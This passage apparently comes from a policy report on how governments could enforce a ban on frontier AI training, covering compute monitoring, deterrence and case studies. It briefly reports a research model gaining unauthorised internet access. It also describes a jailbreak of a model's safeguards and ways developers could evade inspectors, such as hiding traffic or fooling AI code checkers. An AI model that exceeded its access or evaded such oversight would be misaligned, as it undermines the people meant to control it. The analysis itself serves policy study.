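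At some point the clusters become too small to find. Eight chips can perform about 10²³ operations in a year. At the slower rate, that would be enough to reproduce today's 10²⁵ model in a little over four years, and at the faster rate, in a little over one. The usefulness of a compute threshold therefore depends heavily on this rate, which researchers know only to within a factor of 20. But these estimates come from a period of intense and mostly unrestricted research, and a ban that also slowed research would keep the threshold useful for longer.

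Developers could also spread one training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 100 chips each would provide 10,000 chips, though the run would probably take more than 29 days because data travels more slowly between sites than within one. The run would still be illegal under a limit on total compute, but each site would look unimportant. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. A competent group might disguise its traffic, so intelligence agencies might have to look for such projects too.

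Reasoning models can do better when they use more computing on each answer, so a model trained below the threshold might become dangerous if someone ran it for long enough. If that took a great deal of computing, it would probably happen in large data centres that inspectors already watched.

Officials need to find a violation before the training ends. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Both the American and British bills provide for the destruction of illegal systems, but officials could destroy every copy they found and still not know whether an employee had taken one home. A company that trained a model in secret would have trouble selling it openly, because a few chips would not be enough to serve millions of customers. But a few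 chips could be enough for a hacking group or an intelligence agency.

### Monitoring research

The MIRI treaty would restrict research as well as chips, to keep better algorithms from making the compute limit useless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that researchers comply.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. An earlier study by Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them at a larger scale takes more chips, which are easier to find.

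The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development, though the estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by what they target:

- Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects. They include protection for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, search warrants and sting operations.
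- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work there full time, AI systems could check the code for forbidden research, and researchers could submit their plans and papers for review. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no forbidden work was under way.
- Five concern chips that their owners have declared. Inspectors could review training methods and data, for example, or allow the chips to run only approved models.
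- Three are meant to prevent the development or spread of AI systems that can do AI research, and the spread of restricted algorithms and data.

Several of these methods have worked elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A government can make detection by a whistleblower more likely by offering money and protection, though Villasenor treated such detection as a lucky exception.

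Other detection methods look weak. Scher includes lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. A company might fool an AI system that checks its code, or show it only some of the code. Reviewing papers before publication would probably raise harder free speech questions in the United States than counting chips would.

Even imperfect restrictions could make the compute threshold last much longer. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this guess speculative. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former speed, the eight chips in the earlier example would need about 11 to 42 years to catch up, rather than one to four. This assumes that progress slows in proportion to effort, which is uncertain.

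AI systems that can do research themselves are a serious threat to this plan. People can copy them easily, and inspectors would find a program much harder to locate than a team of scientists. But intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people.

### Fifteen ways governments could lose control

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

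| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips, losing track of new chips | Tampering with monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms, new methods that need less training compute | Distributed training, failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one, releasing one, releasing autonomous AI | | |
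| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI, geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

These developments can make one another worse. For example, better algorithms are more dangerous if many chips are missing, because they let the owners of those chips do more with them. If someone builds a dangerous model, governments have to watch the much smaller clusters that can run it, and other states may find that level of inspection unacceptable.

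Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, greatly help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. By this definition, governments might lose control well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Barnett thinks they may not recognise the point of no return, and advises them to start early with measures that cost relatively little. MIRI wants a halt, so it has a reason to stress urgency. But records of who owns the chips would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or require safety tests, and without those records a later government would have fewer choices.

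### Companies at home and states abroad

A government can investigate companies on its own territory in many ways. Under the British draft, inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test an AI system without letting the company watch. The government could order a company to suspend an activity that the government reasonably believed was illegal and could contribute to a superintelligence. Employees who reported violations could get immunity from prosecution, and retaliating against them would be a crime.

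A large American company that secretly trained a model with 10,000 chips under rules like these would have to hide the chips from its suppliers' records, explain its electricity use and trust every engineer involved to keep quiet. More likely, it would disguise the training as permitted work in a declared data centre, which is why Scher wants auditors on site and checks on what the chips are doing. If the government has set up the records and hired the inspectors before the violation begins, detection is much more plausible than Villasenor expected, though not certain. A company that expects to escape notice has little reason to fear the penalties, so the risk of detection also affects whether they deter anyone.

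A few researchers with a small cluster and a new idea would be the hardest domestic violators to find. Scher expects such groups to make slow progress unless they discover a fundamentally better method. Large companies, which sceptics expect to ignore a ban, would be much easier to catch while frontier models still require thousands of chips.

A foreign state can put a data centre on a military base, forbid the staff to talk and turn inspectors away. Other states would have to rely on their intelligence agencies and on defectors. Scher suggests encouraging defection by offering asylum to defectors and their families. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous inputs and some research needs few chips. Other states might still detect a secret programme if it recruited well-known researchers, who would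 disappear from their usual jobs.

Treaties can give inspectors strong rights without ensuring that anyone uses them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Barnett thinks that if only a few states rejected inspections of their AI chips, other states might manage those few through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. That would be much harder if the states rejecting inspections already had enough chips for a large training run. States that complied would also have to convince their rivals that they were not hiding chips, even at military sites they did not want foreigners to enter.

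## Why a large company might break, delay or avoid a ban

A company might train a forbidden model even if inspectors would probably catch it, as long as the profit was large enough. By that reasoning, the fines in current AI laws look too small to deter a large company from breaking a development ban, though prison sentences or the threat of closure might deter it. AI companies have taken legal risks to get books and electricity quickly. But in the best-known cases they had some legal argument, and the industry has also spent a lot of money on influencing the rules.

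### How large a fine would have to be

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime as an ordinary economic choice. According to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if they expect to end up better off than they would by using their time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a punishment deters if

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is what the punishment costs the company, and *G* is the extra profit from breaking the law instead of obeying it.

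Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion expects to gain $20 billion by training a banned model. The chance of punishment is one half, and the fine is 7% of turnover, or $3.5 billion, which is the maximum rate for prohibited uses under the EU's AI Act. The expected fine is then $1.75 billion. To deter this company at the same chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion.

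| Chance of punishment | Fine must exceed | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion | 40% |
| 50% | $40 billion | 80% |
| 25% | $80 billion | 160% |
| 10% | $200 billion | 400% |

Better detection alone would not make the 7% fine a deterrent. Even if punishment were certain, the company would still gain $16.5 billion after paying the $3.5 billion fine.

The calculation changes if the government also takes away the model, as the British draft bill provides. A company that gets caught then loses its gain and pays the fine. In the example, a 7% fine would be enough to deter the company if the chance of punishment were above about 85%. But this assumes that officials find every copy of the model and act before the company has earned much from it.

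For a company that cares only about average profit, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to its size. Founders who have bet billions of dollars on an unproven technology may like risk. If so, hiring more inspectors would deter them more than raising the fine. The studies Becker cited found that the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the size of the punishment, but they covered crimes such as burglary and car theft.

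Becker also expected people to commit fewer crimes when they could earn more legally. Companies therefore have more reason to obey a development ban that lets them keep selling their existing models than one that closes their whole business.

### Why fines deter less than they seem to

A company cannot pay more than it owns. In the example, if a court could collect at most $30 billion from the company, a fine of $40 billion would have the same effect as one of $30 billion. The expected cost would be $15 billion, which is less than the gain. No fine would deter the company unless the chance of punishment rose above two thirds.

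Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full amount they are liable for "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects people and companies that might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

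The problem is usually worse for small companies, which own less. This is a reason to expect fines to work better on large AI companies than on small ones, contrary to the sceptical argument. But a large company can put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to parties that can control what the company does, such as its parent. xAI, for example, now belongs to SpaceX, so a law that also held the parent liable would put much more money at risk.

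Shavell also considered making companies buy liability insurance. Insurers that could monitor companies' behavior would charge careless ones more. If they could not, insured companies might take less care, because the insurer would pay for the damage. Either way, insurance would probably do little to enforce a development ban, since insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes.

Punishment also tends to come late. If a company can earn 20% a year on its investments, a $40 billion fine due in five years costs it about as much as a $16 billion fine today. If the chance of punishment is one in two, the delay cuts the expected cost from $20 billion to about $8 billion.

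The people who decide to break the law may not bear the penalty. A manager who owns shares can sell them at a high price while the forbidden model is making money, then leave. When the company is later fined, whoever owns the shares at that point bears the loss. The manager may therefore want to break a ban even when doing so is bad for the company.

A race gives a company more reason to break a ban, because it may lose business to rivals if it obeys. The $20 billion gain in the example assumes that the company would keep its existing business if it obeyed. Suppose it also expects a rival to train the forbidden model and take $30 billion of that business. Breaking the ban is now worth $50 billion, and the fine would have to exceed $100 billion, twice the company's turnover, to deter it. If the company trusted its rivals to obey, it would not fear this loss, but it might then be tempted to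 break the ban to win their customers.

### Prison, closure and orders to stop

Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Becker measured the cost of prison as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom and comforts, so it is higher for people who would earn more outside prison. The Sanders–Casar bill's maximum of 20 years would be a serious threat to an executive who is already rich. The same maximum would also apply to engineers, who would gain far less from a forbidden model than the founders. A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could refuse to work on it or report it.

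Prosecutors would still have to show what each person knew and did. That may be easier to prove against the engineer who started the training run than against a chief executive who never put an instruction in writing. Prison is also expensive for the state, whereas a fine brings in money.

Dissolution, the bill's "corporate death penalty", takes away all of a company's future profits. If the company in the example is worth $400 billion, a 5% chance of closure is enough to cancel out the $20 billion gain. But the company will also consider whether the government would really close it. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the government would then close it, its expected loss is exactly $20 billion. If it thinks the government is any less likely to act, the threat of closure alone won't deter it.

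Governments have good reasons to hesitate before closing a large AI company. Closure would cut off its customers and put its staff out of work, and it might disrupt the armed forces. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a pollution case against xAI. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, supported the request, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Stanley said that a government version of xAI's Grok gave the military critical support, including in recent attacks on Iran, and that hindering its improvement would harm national security. The plaintiffs sought penalties, pollution controls and a halt to xAI's gas turbines until it had permits, but not the company's closure. Officials who consider those demands a threat to national security would find it much harder to support closing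 the company.

Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A court could make closure less disruptive by selling the company's lawful models and data centres to new owners. Without such a plan, a smaller penalty that the company fully expects may deter it more than the threat of closure.

A court order to stop is much easier to use because it ends the forbidden work and leaves the rest of the business alone. A company that disobeys risks further fines and the arrest of its managers. But 10,000 chips can finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and an ordinary lawsuit would take far longer, so the government would need the power to suspend the work first and argue about it in court afterwards.

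### Anthropic's pirated books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), an order by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded almost 200,000 books, knowing they were unauthorised copies. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million copies from another pirate library in June 2021 and at least two million from a third in July 2022. It could have bought books, but it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

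The threat of legal trouble partly changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024, six months before three authors sued, it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another way to get books. It then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

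Alsup decided that training Claude on books was fair use and so did not infringe copyright. He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought, but he rejected fair use, the company's main defence, for its permanent library of pirated books. In the closing passage of the order, quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), he explained that he had accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies at that stage, and that a trial on those copies and the damages would follow. Anthropic settled before the trial, so no jury decided whether it had broken the law wilfully.

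Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). US copyright law normally allows damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and more than $72 billion. The top of that range is far more than the company earned in a year, which probably helps to explain why it settled.

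The punishment may not have been large enough to make the piracy a mistake. If a copy cost $30 on average, Anthropic could have bought seven million for about $210 million, a seventh of the settlement. But the downloads gave it the books about three years before it started buying them in bulk, and in a race to build the best chatbot, that time may well have been worth more than the difference.

The payments also came late. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four instalments, the first due in October 2025 and the last in September 2027, more than six years after the first download. The judge gave final approval in July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed against the approval.

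The case is good evidence that a company which presents itself as careful will take a legally risky shortcut when it is in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a development ban, because Anthropic risked having to pay damages, its founders did not face 20 years in prison, and the courts had not yet decided whether companies could train AI on books without permission.

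### xAI's gas turbines

xAI's data centre Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but it gets electricity from gas turbines a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It says xAI and a subsidiary installed the turbines between August and December 2025 without the air pollution permits that federal law requires, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. By April there were at least 27. The NAACP puts their potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, at roughly 1,700 tons a year.

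xAI did not simply ignore the permit rules. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The state therefore treated the turbines as "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP's lawyers have long argued that no such loophole exists, as Rozier, in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*, reported.

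Some of xAI's later conduct looks more like defiance. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says drone footage shows turbines running without permits almost two weeks after the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such turbines need them. *NAACP Urges Miss. Judge To Turn Off XAI Gas Turbines* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines and said xAI was adding more instead of fixing the violations. By June, the number of turbines had risen from an initial 18 to 57, Mississippi Today reported.

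On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The ruling seriously weakened xAI's main argument, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law or what it should pay.

The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A full year at the maximum rate would cost xAI about $45 million if a court counted all 27 turbines as one violation, or about $1.2 billion if it counted each turbine separately. xAI is investing $20 billion in its Mississippi data centres, so it might accept even the larger penalty to open them a year earlier.

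Delay also helps the company, because xAI needs the temporary turbines only until it finishes a permanent power plant, which it expects to do in early 2027. Mississippi approved permits for 41 turbines at that plant in March 2026, though opponents have appealed, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The lawsuit took more than six months to get past the request for dismissal. xAI may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time a court decides on a penalty.

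The company also argued that lawsuits by private groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. If the judge had agreed, enforcement would have depended on the federal government, which had asked the court to drop the case. A ban on AI development would have a similar weakness if only an administration that depended on the companies could enforce it.

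### OpenAI and California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is closer in subject to a development ban, though much less restrictive. Since January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting on its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. It admitted that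 the framework's wording was unclear.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. No public finding against OpenAI seems to have followed, so this remains an allegation.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is very small for a company of OpenAI's size. If the chance of punishment is one in two, the fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000 to the company. If large developers follow SB 53, it is probably because complying costs little or because they want to avoid bad publicity and stricter laws. Both motives would be weaker if the law required them to stop building their next product.

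### Legal ways to avoid a ban

A company that wants to keep training can often do so without breaking the law. The most direct way is to challenge the ban in court. If a judge suspends the ban during the case, the company can't be punished for training in that period and can keep whatever it earns. xAI has already used the courts to put Minnesota's law against nudify tools on hold. A large company can easily afford the lawyers, and a year's delay may be worth billions of dollars to it.

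A company could also read a ban's definitions narrowly. xAI relied on the word "mobile" for turbines that together can produce 495 megawatts, and OpenAI relied on a condition in its own framework. If a ban limited training to 10²⁵ operations, a company might train a model with slightly fewer, improve it later and argue that the improvement was a separate training run. Legislators can close such gaps by counting all the training a model has ever received, but they have to anticipate the gaps or amend the law.

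Relocation is harder for the largest companies. Clearview's unpaid European fines show that a company can ignore a regulator where it has no property, but the leading American developers have most of their staff and data centres in the United States. Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, so this may become less of an obstacle. Researchers are easier to move than data centres, and they can go to countries that refuse to cooperate with inspectors.

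A company may also ask for an exemption on national security grounds. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reported in 2025 that Google planned to use this argument against the US government's attempt to break it up. Stanley's statement for xAI shows that officials will sometimes make the argument on a company's behalf. If a ban exempted military work, a company with a defence contract could keep developing stronger models and would be well placed to sell them to the public once the ban ended.

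The easiest way for a company to avoid a ban is to stop it from passing. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and stand to gain a great deal from it. The companies may also use their own AI systems to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case where an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

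AI companies have had some success opposing rules much weaker than a ban. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, according to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest developers document and review the risks of a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic opposed the bill at first but later said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, with concerns about the bill's effect on innovation, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later, California passed a milder law, SB 53.

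The industry's political spending worked less well in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry was divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. After the elections, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, while groups in favour of safety rules had done well. It also found that AI as an issue seemed to decide few votes outside some local races. The results are therefore better evidence that the industry's money failed to secure a friendly Congress than that voters wanted a ban.

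Companies may also benefit if legislators wait. A ban would cause greater losses for everyone as businesses and armies come to depend on AI and investors put more money into data centres that pay off only if models keep improving. Barnett therefore prefers a ban that leaves existing models in use, which would reduce these losses.

### Promises to stop

Some AI companies have promised to stop development if their systems become too dangerous. These promises are even easier to break than a law with a small fine, because the companies can rewrite them.

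In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits this general commitment. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It still provides for delaying a dangerous model in some circumstances, mainly when Anthropic believes it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also commits the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

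Anthropic's reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone, which fits the deterrence condition well. The promise already had this weakness in 2023, when making it required no sacrifice. By 2026, the company had far more to lose by keeping it. Anthropic announced the change openly, but that did not help people who had relied on the promise.

In September 2026, Sanders's office made a broader accusation that major AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so, according to MeriTalk. This is a little too harsh on OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that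 a leading company can stop a large training programme when it wants to, but each lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start again.

### The kind of evasion to expect

Judging by their record, large companies would be more likely to exploit unclear parts of a ban than to defy it openly, as the sceptical argument often assumes they would. They would probably act first, defend a convenient interpretation of the law in court and pay later if they lost. They would also lobby for exemptions and try to have the ban weakened or repealed. When the US government directly ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company obeyed. xAI's use of turbines comes closest to open defiance, but the company had a letter from the state regulator supporting its position.

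The record is a poor guide to secret violations because it omits any that were successfully hidden. Anthropic's downloads began more than three years before the authors sued, and much of what is known about the downloads comes from internal documents and testimony disclosed in the lawsuit. None of these companies has yet faced a law under which its managers could go to prison and its main product could be destroyed. Such a law would give them a stronger reason to obey, but also a stronger reason to hide any violation.

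## When governments have stopped a company or an industry

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but switched both models off worldwide within hours. In 2023 Italy got OpenAI to block ChatGPT almost as quickly. In both cases officials could see whether the company had obeyed, and the service came back within weeks. China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to a ban on AI development, because it outlawed an entire industry that runs on specialised chips. The ban had a large effect at first, but many miners ignored it or came back.

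### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that they could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the finding with the government.

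David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its older models running.

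Sacks justified the order by saying that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put sales of a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew models for that, hardly any developer could release a new one. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

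Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, writing that its models were good but not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports at the time said the problem was more serious, with the bypass opening up the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's later tests contradict those reports, since much weaker models could repeat everything in Amazon's demonstration. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and officials did not have all the results when they acted.

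Some critics suspected another motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend and then trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the original order is harder to justify on technical grounds.

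On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the government concessions that outlasted the order: earlier access to its most powerful models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

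### The legal basis for the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department regularly uses such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June.

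The department cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence if an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about this. But the order also covered a French hospital and a Canadian programmer, and the firm knows of no precedent for using this power against every foreigner.

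It is also doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model's parameters stay on the provider's computers, and the provider sends only the answer to Paris. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

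Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of copying a model should not turn every conversation with it into an export. The government could argue otherwise because foreign companies can use a model's answers to copy its abilities, as Anthropic itself has often warned. The paper compares this to the American rules for software. Showing a foreigner in the United States controlled source code, which programmers write and read, counts as an export, but sharing the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

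Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, and argues that an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might itself count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate them from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this.

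No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A longer ban would have given the company more reason to continue the suit and a judge more time to rule.

Even if the letter was lawful, export law is a poor basis for a development ban. Anthropic's American staff could have kept training a stronger model in an American data centre without showing it to any foreigner. The order did not forbid any training, though it would have slowed such work somewhat by barring foreign employees from using the two models.

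### GPT-5.6 and permission to release a model

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), criticises "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. It asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show certain new models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. It disclaimed any mandatory licensing and, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, left officials to decide which models the framework would cover.

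In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

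Conner (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner had argued earlier, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. Conner also sees the order against Anthropic as a threat to any company that might refuse a "voluntary" request.

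The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 came out. Their description fits that launch well, since OpenAI wanted an open release and waited for approval. It is less certain that OpenAI waited because it feared an export order. Conner infers that motive from the timing, and the company also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

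It is hard to tell how the system has worked since. The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August. One month later, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October. Without published criteria, developers cannot know in advance what officials will object to, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

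### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. Earlier that month, a fault had exposed the titles of some users' chats and some subscribers' payment details.

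OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked visitors from Italy within about a day and refunded subscribers there. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of these changes to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, more than a year and a half after the order to stop had changed the product, and OpenAI challenged the fine.

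OpenAI obeyed the order, but some users got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools that hide a person's location more often. They also found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The order did not require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT anywhere else or to stop training its next model.

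The same authority had less leverage over DeepSeek in January 2025 than it had had over OpenAI, which wanted to keep its Italian customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The authority ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

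Bitcoin miners race to solve a mathematical puzzle using specialised computers, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Like AI data centres, large mines pack thousands of chips into one building and use a great deal of electricity. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, citing financial risks. Several provinces closed mines and cut off their power over the next few weeks. In September the central government banned new mining projects and ordered the gradual closure of existing ones.

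The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's mining from miners' internet addresses. Its figures for China were as follows.

| Date | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
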